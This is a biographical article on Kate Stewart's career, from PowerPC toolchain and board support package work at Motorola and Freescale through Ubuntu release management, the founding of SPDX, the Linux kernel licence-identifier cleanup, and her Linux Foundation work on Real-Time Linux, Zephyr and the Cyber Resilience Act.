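# Kate Stewart: from embedded systems to SPDX and the Linux Foundation

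## Who is Kate Stewart, and what did she do before joining the Linux Foundation?

Kate Stewart is Vice President of Dependable Embedded Systems at the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects. According to the Zephyr Project's *Kate Stewart*, a staff profile, she is responsible for the foundation's licence compliance programmes and works with embedded projects on security and on safety-critical uses, where a failure could injure or kill people. The ELISA Project's *Enabling Linux in Safety Applications (ELISA) Project Expands Premier Membership with NVIDIA*, a 2026 press release, quotes her under the same title. The only source for the date of her promotion to that role, January 2021, is The Org's *Kate Stewart*, a page on a site that compiles organisation charts.

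She is more widely known for her work on software transparency, the effort to let people find out what their software contains. She co-founded SPDX, an open standard for recording the components, licences and origins of software. According to DevSecOps Days, a conference that hosted her, she also led work on formats for such records in groups under two US government agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Before any of that became public policy, she had spent about fifteen years releasing other people's code, first for a chip maker and later for a Linux distribution and an industry consortium. In those jobs she met the difficulties that software transparency is meant to ease.

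### Chips, licences and lists of parts

An embedded system is a computer built into a device, such as a network router, hearing aid or satellite controller, to do a fixed job. A router company usually buys its processor from a chip maker, but it can't use the chip without software. When the power comes on, a small program called the bootloader prepares the memory and loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel needs drivers for the chip's hardware, and the router company's programmers need a compiler to turn their code into instructions the chip can run. A chip maker ships all of this together as a board support package, named after the development board on which customers first try the new chip.

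Much of a board support package can come from open-source projects. The chip maker's engineers then start from a copy of, say, the Linux kernel and alter it to suit the chip. If they keep the altered copy to themselves, they have to redo the alterations when new versions of Linux come out. They can instead send the changes upstream to the original project, whose maintainers review them and carry any they accept into every later version. Rusling (2010) wrote in *Freescale Linux BSP review* that code a company never sends upstream tends not to be sustainable, though some companies still tried that approach.

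Open-source code also comes with conditions. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel, anyone who distributes a program built from the code must make the source available to the people who receive it. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the licence, sued Cisco over GPL code in its Linksys routers. According to Techdirt's *Why Couldn't Cisco And FSF Come To An Agreement?*, the foundation wanted Cisco to release the code, appoint a compliance officer, try to inform past customers and pay money. Working out which conditions apply is laborious, because a package can contain files from many places, each with its own licence. Even the kernel, which as a whole is under version 2 of the GPL, has files under many different licences, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers.

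A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a structured list of the components in a piece of software and the relationships between them. Stewart gave roughly that definition in *From Manager to Open Source Security Pioneer* (2025), a podcast episode from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). If someone finds a flaw in a common library, a manufacturer with SBOMs can look up which of its products include that library. The relationships matter because a product may have a library's source code in its files without the flawed part ending up in the finished program. Stewart said that code cannot make a package vulnerable if it was never compiled into that package.

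### Compilers and PowerPC

Stewart earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Manitoba in 1985, through a co-operative programme that combines study with paid work, and a master's from the University of Waterloo in 1987. Both dates come from the Linux Foundation's *Kate Stewart* (2018), which also says she worked as a developer in Canada, Australia and the United States. The Australian job may be the one The Org lists at Intelligence Services Pty. Ltd. from May to October 1987. The Org also lists an undated post at SES Inc., where she reportedly worked on a visual language for programming parallel computers. No other source supports the 1987 job's dates or the SES post.

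The evidence for the IBM job is stronger, because Stewart described it herself in an August 2011 interview with Amber Graner for an Ubuntu community news site. She said that she worked on compilers for a Unix-based operating system at IBM in the early 1990s, and that this was her introduction to open source. She later did some work on the GNU toolchain (the free compiler and its companion programs) for PowerPC, a processor architecture that Apple, IBM and Motorola had agreed to develop together in 1991. According to Freescale (2004), PowerPC derived from IBM's POWER architecture, and IBM and Motorola engineers built it at a jointly owned research centre in Austin, Texas.

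She then moved from development into management. For about ten years, until 2010, she ran teams at Motorola's semiconductor business, which Motorola spun off as Freescale in 2004. The teams did "bring-up", getting software to run on a new chip for the first time, and produced board support packages from Linux, the GNU toolchain and the U-Boot bootloader. She told Graner that, with test versions and revisions of the silicon, they were releasing a package every week. They also worked with the hardware architects on the next generation of chips. LXer, introducing a report on a talk she gave in 2010, concluded that a company selling boards to people who want an operating system on them has to operate as a sort of Linux distributor.

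Customers pushed her towards upstream work. Her teams could get Linux running in their own laboratory, but she told OpenSSF that, for customers, a port did not exist until the Linux project had accepted the code. Customers had reason to care, because a router maker that builds on a private copy of the kernel depends on its chip supplier for every later update, and the supplier may stop supporting an old chip long before the routers wear out.

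To send code upstream, Stewart had to persuade Motorola's lawyers. Some GNU projects asked contributors to sign over the copyright in their changes to the Free Software Foundation, and an employer that owns its engineers' work has to agree to this. It was a strange request for a hardware company, which would be giving property to an organisation known for enforcing its licences and letting competitors use the result. Stewart argued that the risk was small and that the company could sell more chips. She persuaded the lawyers, then had to do it again when Motorola spun off Freescale, which had new ones. In 2011 she called the experience a good education in persistence and in the importance of licensing. It also seems to have left her with a lasting interest in such agreements. *KateStewart*, her page on the Ubuntu wiki, lists her as a participant in Project Harmony, an effort to standardise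 agreements between projects and their contributors.

Stewart's accounts of how she got into open source do not quite agree. In 2025 she told OpenSSF that she had started as a manager and not as a developer, which is hard to reconcile with the compiler work she had described in 2011. The 2011 account is more specific and closer to the events, and it clearly describes her working with GNU tools as a developer before she managed anyone. But using or adapting open-source tools inside a company is different from taking part in the projects that make them, and she probably began taking part when she moved into management. FOSDEM's *Kate Stewart* (2026), a speaker page for a large open-source conference, credits her with more than 25 years of work with open-source communities. That puts the start at about 2000, when her management job at Motorola began, rather than in the early 1990s.

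The 2025 account also gets the chronology wrong. Stewart recalled that Apple had just finished leaving PowerPC when her Motorola team turned to Linux. But Apple announced its move to Intel processors in 2005, after Freescale had become a separate company, and Morgan (2006), in *IBM, Freescale Reunite for the Sake of the Power Processors*, treated both departures as recent. So the first round with the lawyers came before Apple left. Her 2011 version fits better. In it, the PowerPC work that remained after Apple left was for boards used in networking equipment.

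Most of this is her own testimony, but one small piece of outside evidence suggests that kernel developers knew her. In *The 2006 Linux Kernel Summit*, a reader's comment beneath a news report, aegl (2006) identifies a woman standing in the second row as Kate Stewart from Freescale. USENIX (2006) ran the summit by invitation only and intended it for the core of the kernel development team, so a manager from a chip company was an unusual guest.

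### Releasing Ubuntu

In August 2010 Stewart moved to Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, as release manager. Ubuntu is a Linux distribution, a complete operating system combining the kernel with thousands of other programs from upstream projects. The post had been empty for a while. An update to Ubuntu 10.04 was due on 29 July, but that month a notice on the Ubuntu Wiki (2010) postponed it to 12 August because Ubuntu had no full-time release manager. The update then slipped to 17 August. Williamson (2010), in *10.04.1 Release Schedule Update (Part Two)*, apologised for the second delay and introduced Stewart as Steve Langasek's successor. She was to ease into the role over the following months and take on version 11.04 full-time.

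Ubuntu's version numbers give the year and month of release, and a new version comes out every six months. The cycle that Stewart described to Graner starts with three or four months in which developers pull in the newest work from upstream projects. So much changes in this period that the monthly test images, the alphas, only have to stay basically functional for developers and testers. (An image is a single file from which a user can install the whole system.)

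Feature freeze comes next. After that date, new features need the release team's approval, and developers turn to fixing bugs and polishing, according to the Ubuntu Fridge's *Multi-touch Support Lands in Maverick* (2010), a notice for version 10.10. Anyone who wanted an exception had to believe that the addition would not cause more problems than it fixed. The slower pace gives people time to find faults that appear when separately written programs run together. The betas that follow are meant for a wider public.

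Every alpha, beta and final release also goes through a shorter routine of its own:

1. The release team restricts changes to the archive, the central store of packages, with a "soft" or "hard" freeze.
2. Testers run the images through mandatory and optional test cases, and developers fix the "blockers", bugs that stop a usable image from being built or started.
3. Once a set of images has no blockers, the team works with the web team to publish it, checks the links and reviews the release notes.
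4. The announcement goes out by email.

The team may still replace an image until that email goes out. Stewart asked eager people to wait, because early downloads slowed the last tests and users might get a flawed file.

Stewart's own part was largely coordination. On her wiki page, she listed weekly meetings to collect each team's status, reviews of the main open bugs, and the release notes. Colleagues praised her on the same page, though they were supporting her application for Ubuntu membership and had reason to be generous. Their specific comments are more useful. Colin Watson, who helped her get started, credited her with organising high-priority bugs from early in the cycle, and Steve Conklin credited her with helping through major changes to how Ubuntu released its kernels.

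Ubuntu's scale was new to her. At Freescale she tracked about 500 open-source projects, and only three of them changed quickly, presumably the kernel, U-Boot and the toolchain. On 12 August 2011 Ubuntu had 18,558 packages and 12 official flavours, which are variants for different users, such as Ubuntu Server and the lightweight Lubuntu. That is about 37 packages for each Freescale project, but the comparison is rough because one project can produce several packages. Freescale's engineers changed the kernel themselves for a few large customers, while the applications on top hardly changed. At Ubuntu the kernel changes came mostly from upstream and from manufacturers, and she had to learn about the applications. She told Graner that it was very hard to work out what a given change would affect after a freeze, and whether it made the product better overall.

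That is a problem of dependencies. A program relies on libraries, which rely on other libraries, often in particular versions, and an update to one can break something several steps away. Stewart told OpenSSF that she learned at Canonical to make sure the whole chain was satisfied and coherent. She said she also learned there about zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists. A distribution has to get fixes to its users quickly without breaking their systems, and versions already in use need fixes for years. Her activities at the time partly support her account. She started fortnightly meetings on updates to released versions, and her list of talks includes one for the 2012 linux.conf.au conference on mining package data to assess the risks of updates. She also dealt with licences again, as she had at Freescale. Launchpad, Ubuntu's development site, lists among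 her assignments a proposal to check the licence of every file in a new package against the licence that the package declares.

Canonical abolished the job in 2012. Stewart (2012), in *Future Releases*, told colleagues on 12 October that "headcount consolidation" meant there would be no dedicated release manager, and that she would stay in her role until 28 October to complete version 12.10. She had held the job for a little under two years and three months, less than the two and a half years she remembered in 2025. In that time she worked on four regular releases, from 11.04 to 12.10, or five counting the one during which she was settling in. Randal (2012), in *Future Releases*, called her work amazing but thought the change might benefit Ubuntu, because there had been tension over a company hiring someone for a role so central to a community project. She also asked who would now run the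 weekly meeting and make sure critical bugs weren't missed because each team left them to another.

### Linaro

Stewart next worked at Linaro, which Corbet (2013), in *Some impressions from Linaro Connect*, described as an industry consortium for improving Linux on Arm processors. Many competing companies make chips based on Arm designs, and Linaro let them share the kernel and compiler work they all needed. It had 25 member companies by July 2013, according to Linaro (2013). According to an earlier Linaro overview, a steering committee with one representative from each member set priorities in fortnightly calls and quarterly meetings. Working groups did the engineering in the open, while separate "landing teams" worked under non-disclosure agreements.

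As director of product management, Stewart drew up the roadmaps. She told OpenSSF that this meant finding out where companies in the Arm world wanted to collaborate, and on what. Little else about her time there is on record, though the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Kate Stewart* has a line about enabling the ecosystem for arm64, the 64-bit version of the architecture. Only The Org gives exact dates, January 2013 to May 2015, but they fit her recollection of a couple of years. In 2015 she joined the Linux Foundation, whose lawyers, she said, already knew her from SPDX.

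## How did SPDX begin, and what was her part in it?

Stewart began working on SPDX in her last year at Freescale, where her teams had to check the licence of every part of a board support package before shipping it. She recalled in Petersson's (2025) podcast episode, *A deep dive into the SBOM format SPDX*, that colleagues at Wind River and MontaVista, which sold embedded Linux, were doing the same checks. The companies had no way of sharing what they found.

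Stewart, Odence and Rockett (2010), in *Software Package Data Exchange (SPDX™) Specification*, traced the difficulty to the mixture of licences inside packages, which meant that reviewers couldn't rely on the licence a package declared. They usually ran a scanner, a program that searches files for licence text, and then checked its results by hand. Companies that reviewed the same version of a library were repeating each other's work. Suppliers also had to report their findings in whatever format each customer asked for.

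### From LinuxCon to version 1.0

In autumn 2009 Stewart went to LinuxCon, a Linux Foundation conference, and looked for people with the same problem. Phil Odence of Black Duck Software, which sold tools for managing open-source code, met her there. In a blog post the following summer, *SPDX and LF's Open Compliance Program*, he remembered her "chirping about for other birds of her feather". He credited the Linux Foundation with giving the effort a home in FOSSBazaar, its working group on managing open-source software. Drafting began there in February 2010 under the name "Package Facts", according to the SPDX project's timeline.

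The minutes of 3 June list Stewart, representing Freescale, and Odence as the group's co-chairs (SPDX Working Group, 2010). Of the 32 people on the roll, 12 joined that day's call, including Mark Gisi of Wind River. Nobody on the roll was from MontaVista, so that company may have had the same problem without helping to solve it.

Stewart's main item that day was a draft list of short names for licences. She had drawn on the names used by the Open Source Initiative (which approves open-source licences) and by the Fedora and Debian distributions, and on a proposal from Kim Weins of OpenLogic. Stewart mostly followed Weins in putting a hyphen between the name and the version number, but kept "GPLv2" because people already wrote it that way. Much of the discussion was about this inconsistency. The group let the exception stand, but it was gone by version 1.0, which uses "GPL-2.0".

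Gary O'Neall and Bill Schineller worked on making the format readable by software. O'Neall, a consultant who examines code when one company buys another, later wrote many of the SPDX tools. Stewart told Petersson that he had kept the standard grounded in what people could implement. Esteban Rockett, a lawyer at Motorola, dealt with the trademark. The Linux Foundation's *SPDX Workgroup Releases Software Package Data Exchange Standard to Widespread Industry Support* (2011) calls him a co-founder, and a later Linux Foundation biography calls Stewart "one of the original founders". "Founder" is a loose title here, since the group thanked thirty contributors in its August 2010 draft, SPDX (2010). There is more specific evidence that Stewart looked for collaborators, co-chaired the group and drafted its licence names.

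The Linux Foundation made SPDX part of its new Open Compliance Program that August, and the group rushed out a beta months ahead of schedule. Stewart moved to Canonical that month and kept working on SPDX alongside her Ubuntu releases. Odence had expected version 1.0 in the autumn, but it took another year, during which HP, Texas Instruments, Wind River and others tried out the beta. The project's wiki, SPDX (2011), shows that Stewart uploaded the official text on 17 August 2011, the day of the release.

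### What an SPDX document records

An SPDX 1.0 document describes one package. It records when it was made and by which person, organisation or tool, which helps a reader judge how reliable it is. It identifies the package, says where to download it, and can name both its supplier and its originator. In an example from the SPDX 1.0 specification, Red Hat supplies a library that originally came from the Free Software Foundation. The document then lists every file with its copyright notices and licences. Reviewers can add their names afterwards.

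The document also includes a verification code, so that recipients can check that it belongs to the software they received. A tool calculates the code by running each file through SHA-1, a function that turns any file into a fingerprint of 40 characters. It then sorts the fingerprints, with the file names attached, and runs the list through SHA-1 again. A change to any file changes the result. The calculation skips the SPDX document itself, so a supplier can put the document inside the package. Version 1.1 corrected a flaw in this method a year later.

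For the package as a whole, an SPDX document separately lists the licence the package's authors declare, the licences found in its files and the licence the document's creator concludes governs it. If that conclusion differs from the others, the creator has to explain why.

Stewart, Odence and Rockett wrote that SPDX was meant to pass on facts from which professionals could make their own judgements. The specification leaves out legal interpretation, patents and what the recipient does with the data. Companies would probably not have shared anything otherwise. Two companies can agree that a file has a GPL notice even if their lawyers disagree about what the GPL requires, and few suppliers would want to give customers anything resembling legal advice. The concluded licence fits the principle less well, since somebody has to reach the conclusion. Under the specification, that conclusion should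 be "reasonably objective", and a creator who is uncomfortable giving one can decline.

It also has two values for when no licence is given. For a file, `NONE` means the creator looked and found no licence information. `NOASSERTION` means the creator did not look, or chose not to say, and the reader should infer nothing from it. In the concluded-licence field, `NOASSERTION` can also mean the creator tried but failed to reach a conclusion.

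Suppose that a small package has three source files, and that a separate file called COPYING puts the package under the MIT licence, which is short and permissive. Using current identifiers, the entries might be:

| File | Licence information in the file | Concluded licence |
|---|---|---|
| `driver.c` | GPL-2.0-only, MIT (the notice offers a choice) | `GPL-2.0-only OR MIT` |
| `parser.c` | BSD-3-Clause | `BSD-3-Clause` |
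| `util.c` | NONE | `MIT` |

The creator found no licence information in `util.c` and concluded from COPYING that the MIT licence applied. For a program compiled from all three files, the expression is `(GPL-2.0-only OR MIT) AND BSD-3-Clause AND MIT`. `OR` means the user can choose either licence, and `AND` means the terms on both sides apply. A company that picks MIT for the driver has to follow the MIT and BSD terms.

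The parentheses matter because SPDX rules apply `AND` before `OR`, much as multiplication comes before addition. Without them, the expression would offer a choice between the GPL alone and everything else, and a company that chose the GPL might wrongly ignore the BSD terms on `parser.c`.

`WITH` adds an exception to a licence. The kernel uses `GPL-2.0 WITH Linux-syscall-note` for header files that ordinary programs need to communicate with it. The note explains that a program doesn't fall under the GPL merely because it makes normal requests to the kernel.

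Version 1.0 had only a simple form of license expression, with "and" and "or" in lower case. Version 2.0 introduced the fuller syntax. SPDX's *license expression syntax* (2014), the legal team's proposal, thanks Gisi for driving it.

The list of licence names spread faster than SPDX documents did. By late 2013 it had more than 200 licences, according to *Advancing the Software Package Data Exchange* (Odence, Lamons and Lovejoy, 2013). The Open Source Initiative had adopted the short names, and Debian, openSUSE and several scanners supported them. U-Boot, the bootloader in Stewart's old Freescale packages, had begun putting them in its source files to state each file's licence in one line, which a project could do without producing an SPDX document.

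### Labelling the Linux kernel

The kernel was a much larger job. Many of its files had no licence notice. By default they fell under the kernel's own licence, version 2 of the GPL, but compliance tools had trouble detecting this. The notices in other files were inconsistent. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, guessed that typos, spacing and comment styles had produced about 700 versions of the same standard wording. In 2017 a small team set out to add a line such as `SPDX-License-Identifier: GPL-2.0` to each file.

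Kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman sent Torvalds the first patches on 2 November 2017. His message, Greg KH (2017), *License cleanup*, explains how the team chose the identifiers. Philippe Ombredanne of nexB ran the company's scanner, ScanCode, on the 60,537 files of kernel 4.13. He put the results in a spreadsheet beside those from a Wind River scanner and spot-checked a few thousand files. Stewart then compared the two sets of results file by file to decide which identifier each file should have.

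If neither scanner found any trace of a licence, the kernel's default applied. If both found the same licence, the team accepted it. When the scanners disagreed, someone opened the file, which usually settled the matter. Stewart took the remaining unclear cases to lawyers working with the Linux Foundation, and the team set aside any file still in doubt.

She also obtained a scan from a third tool, FOSSology, and used it to recheck some of the disagreements. This check was limited because Wind River's scanner was partly built on an older version of FOSSology, so the two could share mistakes. Thomas Gleixner, another kernel developer, made his own spot checks, including about 15,000 files outside the interface headers.

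Stewart, Ombredanne and Gleixner, with some help from the lawyers, logged more than 70 hours of manual review, or about four seconds for each of the 60,537 files. "File by file" must therefore mean that Stewart went through the rows of the spreadsheet, most of which needed only a glance, rather than reading the source of every file.

The first patches added one line to each of 12,591 files, about a fifth of those the team had assessed:

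- 11,139 ordinary files with no licence information became `GPL-2.0`.
- 930 interface headers with no licence information became `GPL-2.0 WITH Linux-syscall-note`.
- 522 interface headers that already had a licence received a matching identifier with the same note.

Ombredanne spent another ten hours that week checking 12,461 files from an early version of the patches, and found 20 that needed minor corrections. Gleixner wrote the script that inserted the lines, and Kroah-Hartman refined and ran it. The patches list Kroah-Hartman as author and Stewart as a reviewer, so anyone who looks only at authorship in the kernel's history will miss her part. According to the accompanying text, the patches are based on work by Stewart, Gleixner and Ombredanne.

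Torvalds accepted the patches the same day, but some maintainers were less happy. Rob Herring was concerned about the files that describe a device's hardware to the kernel. These are often available under either the GPL or the MIT licence, and some authors might have meant to offer that choice but forgotten the notice. He thought the people responsible for those files should have had a chance to comment, and that the work seemed rushed. Kroah-Hartman replied that the files had been under the GPL by default all along, so the new line changed nothing.

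He was probably right about the law, but Herring had a point about the record. In SPDX terms, these files had `NONE` as their licence information and GPL-2.0 as their concluded licence. The new line shows only the conclusion, and a later reader could easily mistake it for the author's own declaration. Gleixner did publish the data behind the patches, with both scanners' results and the conclusion for each file.

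Gleixner (2017), in *LICENSES*, began his message of 12 November with an apology. He admitted that the process had been "suboptimal" and that the team should have posted its documentation first, but had been too absorbed in the analysis and labelling, which had taken ten months. The documentation, which Stewart reviewed, told developers where to put the SPDX licence line and how to use `AND`, `OR` and `WITH`. It also set up a directory for the full licence texts, divided into preferred licences, those meant only for existing or imported code, and exceptions.

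Russell King said that this addressed many of his concerns about the labelling. Jonas Öberg of the Free Software Foundation Europe pointed out that each licence text began with the same kind of line as the source files, so a tool might wrongly identify the text of the GPL as being under the GPL itself. He suggested a different label, and Gleixner agreed.

### Version 2.0 and the ISO standard

Version 1 of SPDX had no explicit way to show that one package contained another, as when a router's software includes a web server that includes an encryption library. Version 2.0, which the Linux Foundation (2015) announced on 12 May 2015, let one document describe several packages and state how packages and files relate to each other. The SPDX project called this the biggest enhancement and said that serious planning for it had begun in 2012.

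O'Neall told Petersson that everyone would like dependencies to form a tree, in which each component branches into smaller ones. About 90% of the time they do. But sometimes two components depend on each other, so the format has to allow for loops even though they make the tools harder to write.

The Linux Foundation named Canonical among the organisations behind SPDX 1.0 and Linaro among those behind 2.0. Stewart worked for each at the time and may well have been the reason they were listed, though colleagues could have taken part too. Freescale, which she had already left, is on neither list. Odence chaired the group as a whole, and in 2018 the Linux Foundation described Stewart as the specification lead.

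Asked whether SPDX had begun with licensing, Stewart said its root was transparency, while O'Neall said compliance. The charter in the 1.0 specification is closer to O'Neall's answer, since its stated aim is to help with "license and other policy compliance". Security became more important as the format grew. O'Neall recalled a meeting at the University of Nebraska Omaha, a couple of years into the project, where it became clear that security specialists needed almost exactly the same data. Version 2.1, in 2016, let users link packages to databases of known vulnerabilities. It also added "snippets", for parts of a file with a different origin or licence from the rest.

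After version 2.2 in May 2020, the project prepared a revision, 2.2.1, to submit to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO/IEC (2021) published it as ISO/IEC 5962:2021, dated 24 August 2021. The Linux Foundation's *SPDX Becomes Internationally Recognized Standard for Software Bill of Materials* (2021) quotes Stewart and identifies her as co-lead of the technical team. DevSecOps Days still lists her in that role.

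### Use, and the quality of the data

Companies were slow to adopt the full documents. In spring 2013 the SPDX group surveyed about 100 people, and roughly two-thirds said an industry standard for exchanging software bills of materials was important or very important. The group had advertised the survey on its own website, at Linux Foundation events and on open-source mailing lists, so the respondents were probably more interested than most. Even so, only a handful of their organisations produced SPDX documents or required them from suppliers. Wind River was well ahead, with more than 700 SPDX files in its Linux product, one for each package.

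By 2021 SPDX had more users. Microsoft said SPDX was its preferred SBOM format for the software it produced, and Sony used a template based on SPDX Lite, a smaller version of the standard. Gisi said Wind River had been giving customers SPDX files for eight years and that a single format had lowered its costs. These statements come from the press release for the ISO standard, which was unlikely to include criticism, but independent research also finds wide use. *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) treats SPDX and CycloneDX, a rival format, as the two leading ones.

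The licence data in these files is often poor. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested tools that generate SBOMs automatically and found that every one was less than 20% accurate on licences and suppliers. Only one tool wrote SPDX and the others wrote CycloneDX, so the format can't be the main cause. Part of the problem is missing data in the sources the tools consult. For example, the Python package index may return "none" as the licence of a package called elasticsearch, although the project's web page clearly states one. A tool that copied this into an SPDX document as `NONE` would be recording that the files contain no licence, when the index is only missing the information. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), which covers 10,000 GitHub repositories, also investigates why licence information goes missing.

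The SPDX group had an early warning of this in 2013, when it compared the output of several tools and found that parts of the specification needed to be clearer before different tools would produce consistent documents. Clearer rules can't supply information that a project never recorded, though, and the 2026 accuracy study concluded that repositories have to improve along with the tools. A licence identifier in each source file would help any tool that reads the files. Adding identifiers afterwards takes a lot of work, and the kernel team needed ten months of analysis before it could label the first fifth of its files.

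## What has she done for embedded open-source software at the Linux Foundation?

The Linux Foundation's lawyers, who knew Stewart from SPDX, brought her in to deal with a problem that she did not name when she told OpenSSF about it. Once she had helped solve it, her new colleagues realised that she understood embedded systems and asked her to raise money for a real-time version of Linux. Much of her work since has been on similar projects.

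She started as Senior Director of Strategic Programs. The Org dates her promotion to vice president to January 2021, and press releases roughly confirm this. She still had the old title in the Zephyr Project's *Google and Facebook Select Zephyr RTOS for Next Generation Products* (2020), dated 30 September 2020, and she was vice president by 7 January 2021, when the Zephyr Project (2021) announced new members.

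Her official biographies say that she "launched" Real-Time Linux, Zephyr and ELISA, meaning that she organised the projects rather than wrote the software. Companies pay to join a Linux Foundation project, and a governing board manages its affairs. Engineers from those companies and elsewhere write the code, and in Zephyr's case a technical steering committee votes on features and on whether a release is ready. Stewart is Zephyr's project director. The Zephyr Project's *Project Staff* describes the job of the foundation's employees as keeping the project healthy, growing and independent of any one vendor.

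### Real-Time Linux

A real-time system must always respond within a fixed time. Suppose a robot arm must stop within one millisecond of a sensor detecting someone's hand. A computer that usually reacts in a tenth of a millisecond but occasionally takes 20 milliseconds would be dangerous. Ordinary Linux can behave like this because an urgent program sometimes has to wait for kernel work that can't be interrupted. PREEMPT_RT, a set of patches that makes nearly all of the kernel interruptible, puts a limit on the wait.

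Thomas Gleixner, who later worked with Stewart on the kernel's licence labels, started the real-time patches in 2005, according to heise online's *Real-time capable Linux 6.12 released*. Ten years later they were still outside the main kernel, and somebody had to adapt them to new versions. Stewart's customers at Freescale had wanted to avoid this problem.

The foundation announced its Real-Time Linux project in October 2015. OSADL (2015), an association that had itself been raising money for the patches, explained that the new project was meant to raise enough to get them merged. According to the Linux Foundation, Google joined at the highest level, National Instruments, OSADL and Texas Instruments joined at the level below, and Altera, ARM, Intel and IBM joined below them. Freescale, Stewart's old employer, also paid in, and the Linux Foundation's *Freescale Makes Significant Investment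 in Real Time Linux* says that the project supported Gleixner and his team. *New Collaborative Group to Speed Real-Time Linux* noted with some surprise that Red Hat was not a member, although two of the main developers worked there.

The difficult changes were already in the kernel, so the last step was small. Gleixner (2024), in *[GIT pull] sched/rt for v6.12-rc1*, asked Torvalds on 20 September to accept three one-line patches by Sebastian Andrzej Siewior that let people switch on PREEMPT_RT for 64-bit Arm, RISC-V and x86 processors. Torvalds (2024), in *Linux 6.12-rc1*, confirmed on 29 September that the first test version of Linux 6.12 included the feature as an option for expert users.

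Stewart told OpenSSF that getting the patches into the kernel had taken eight years, but it took nearly nine from the project's announcement. Gleixner, Siewior and many others did the engineering. Stewart's part was the funding pool, and the evidence that she assembled it comes from her and her official biographies. The patches spent ten years outside the kernel before the pool existed and were merged within nine years afterwards. That suggests the money helped, though Gleixner's team might have finished the work more slowly without it.

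### How Zephyr began

Even a slimmed-down Linux is too big for many devices. Zephyr, a real-time operating system (RTOS), can run in under 8 kilobytes of storage and 5 kilobytes of working memory, according to *Zephyr RTOS*, Stewart's (2026) slides for a talk marking the project's tenth year. Zephyr also comes with drivers and the software for Bluetooth, USB and other connections. Developers include only the parts they need in the finished program, or image.

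In TFiR's *How Zephyr RTOS Solves Safety Certification, SBOM, and Edge AI*, a May 2026 interview, Stewart traced Zephyr to a small operating system for satellites. She said that it had been fully safety-certified, that Wind River bought and shelved it, and that Intel found it after buying Wind River. Intel's *The Zephyr Story* supports part of this. The first code came from Wind River in late 2014 and was based on a system called VxMicro. But according to Intel, some products were already running the code, so the code can't have been entirely shelved. Intel's account also doesn't mention satellites or a certificate.

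Intel's developers and their partners made about 7,000 changes before the public launch. They replaced the build system, wrote the first drivers and removed features they couldn't release as open source. So the system already worked before the foundation needed "someone to run it", as Stewart put it. The Linux Foundation (2016) announced Zephyr on 17 February, with support for four boards and backing from Intel, NXP, Synopsys and UbiquiOS.

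Many small operating systems already existed, so the foundation first asked open-source developers whether they wanted another. According to the Zephyr Project's *Zephyr at 10 Years* (2026), the developers asked for security, safety certification and a well-integrated set of components. Connected devices, which the industry calls the "internet of things" (IoT), had a reputation for poor security, and Stewart recalled a joke from the time that the S in IoT stood for security.

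The project has surveyed developers every year since about 2018, and Stewart told TFiR that the answers help justify spending on improvements. Testing is one of the larger costs, particularly for Bluetooth. The steering committee includes people elected by other contributors as well as representatives of member companies.

### Security

Zephyr's security committee first met the day after the launch, according to Stewart, and now meets every two weeks. Its first big achievement was getting Zephyr approved as a CVE Numbering Authority in 2017. CVE identifiers are the standard public labels for software flaws, so a researcher, a manufacturer and a hospital's IT department can tell when they are discussing the same flaw. A numbering authority can issue identifiers for flaws in its own software. Stewart and some of the committee had to ask the scheme's organizers how a project, rather than a company,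 could qualify.

Zephyr also worked through the Core Infrastructure Initiative's best-practice badges, which OpenSSF now runs. A project answers a long list of questions about practices such as testing and handling vulnerability reports, and automated checks cover some of the answers. Zephyr earned the basic badge, then lost it because some links on its website had stopped working. Stewart said this persuaded the team that the badge was more than a paper exercise, and they went on to earn silver and gold. According to her slides, Zephyr earned gold in 2018, and she thought it was the fourth or fifth project to do so, ahead of Linux.

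A project can earn a badge for good habits and still have insecure code. Stewart told TFiR that an outside audit found a number of problems when the team "thought we were doing okay". OpenSSF's Scorecard is an automated rating of security practices. Stewart told OpenSSF that the committee had doubted it was relevant to Zephyr until an incident had members talking over a weekend. She recalled that the project's score then rose from the fifties to 78 out of 100.

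Since version 2.6, in 2021, Zephyr has been able to produce SBOMs during a build. With a couple of extra commands, a developer gets three linked SPDX documents:

- One lists the Zephyr source files.
- Another lists the source files of the developer's own application.
- The third describes the finished build and uses cryptographic fingerprints to point back to the source files that went into it.

A company that makes a wired sensor can therefore check the build document and see that a flawed Bluetooth file is not in its product. This is especially useful with Zephyr because two products can use the same version but share very little code.

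### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for products with digital elements, from smart locks to industrial controllers. Manufacturers must assess the risks, design the product securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. They must also produce an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. Zephyr's build document is much more detailed, but manufacturers must still account for software outside the Zephyr image, such as the firmware of a separate radio chip.

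The Act places most of the duties on manufacturers and has lighter rules for "stewards", organisations that support open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewart's slides go through Zephyr's duties as a steward article by article. The project already had a security policy and a way to report flaws, and as a numbering authority it was used to working with outside bodies. It had not yet chosen which official incident response team would be its European contact. In May 2026 Stewart hoped to settle this over the summer and expected to follow Linux's choice, but it was still undecided in August. Under the Act as adopted, reporting duties were to start on 11 September.

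Zephyr's main change for manufacturers came on 8 March 2025, when its steering committee extended support for long-term support releases, the versions that receive fixes for longest, from two and a half years to five. These releases get the usual maintenance for the first half of that time and only security and critical fixes after that, which keeps the work manageable for maintainers. A company that starts selling a product two years after the Zephyr release it uses still gets only three years of support, and must then move to a newer release or make the fixes itself.

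Stewart is less sure about the deadlines for reporting. Zephyr promises to respond to a vulnerability report within seven days and to fix the flaw upstream within 30. It then waits another 60 days before publishing the details, making the full embargo 90 days. The delay gives manufacturers time to update devices that may be hard to reach. But under the Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Stewart told OpenSSF that she didn't yet see a clean answer.

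The conflict arises only when someone is exploiting the flaw, because otherwise the 24-hour clock doesn't start. If evidence of attacks arrives on day 10 of the embargo, the manufacturer must warn an incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency by day 11, but this warning doesn't go to the public. The duty to tell affected users is a harder problem, because a flaw disclosed to every owner of a smart lock won't stay secret until day 90.

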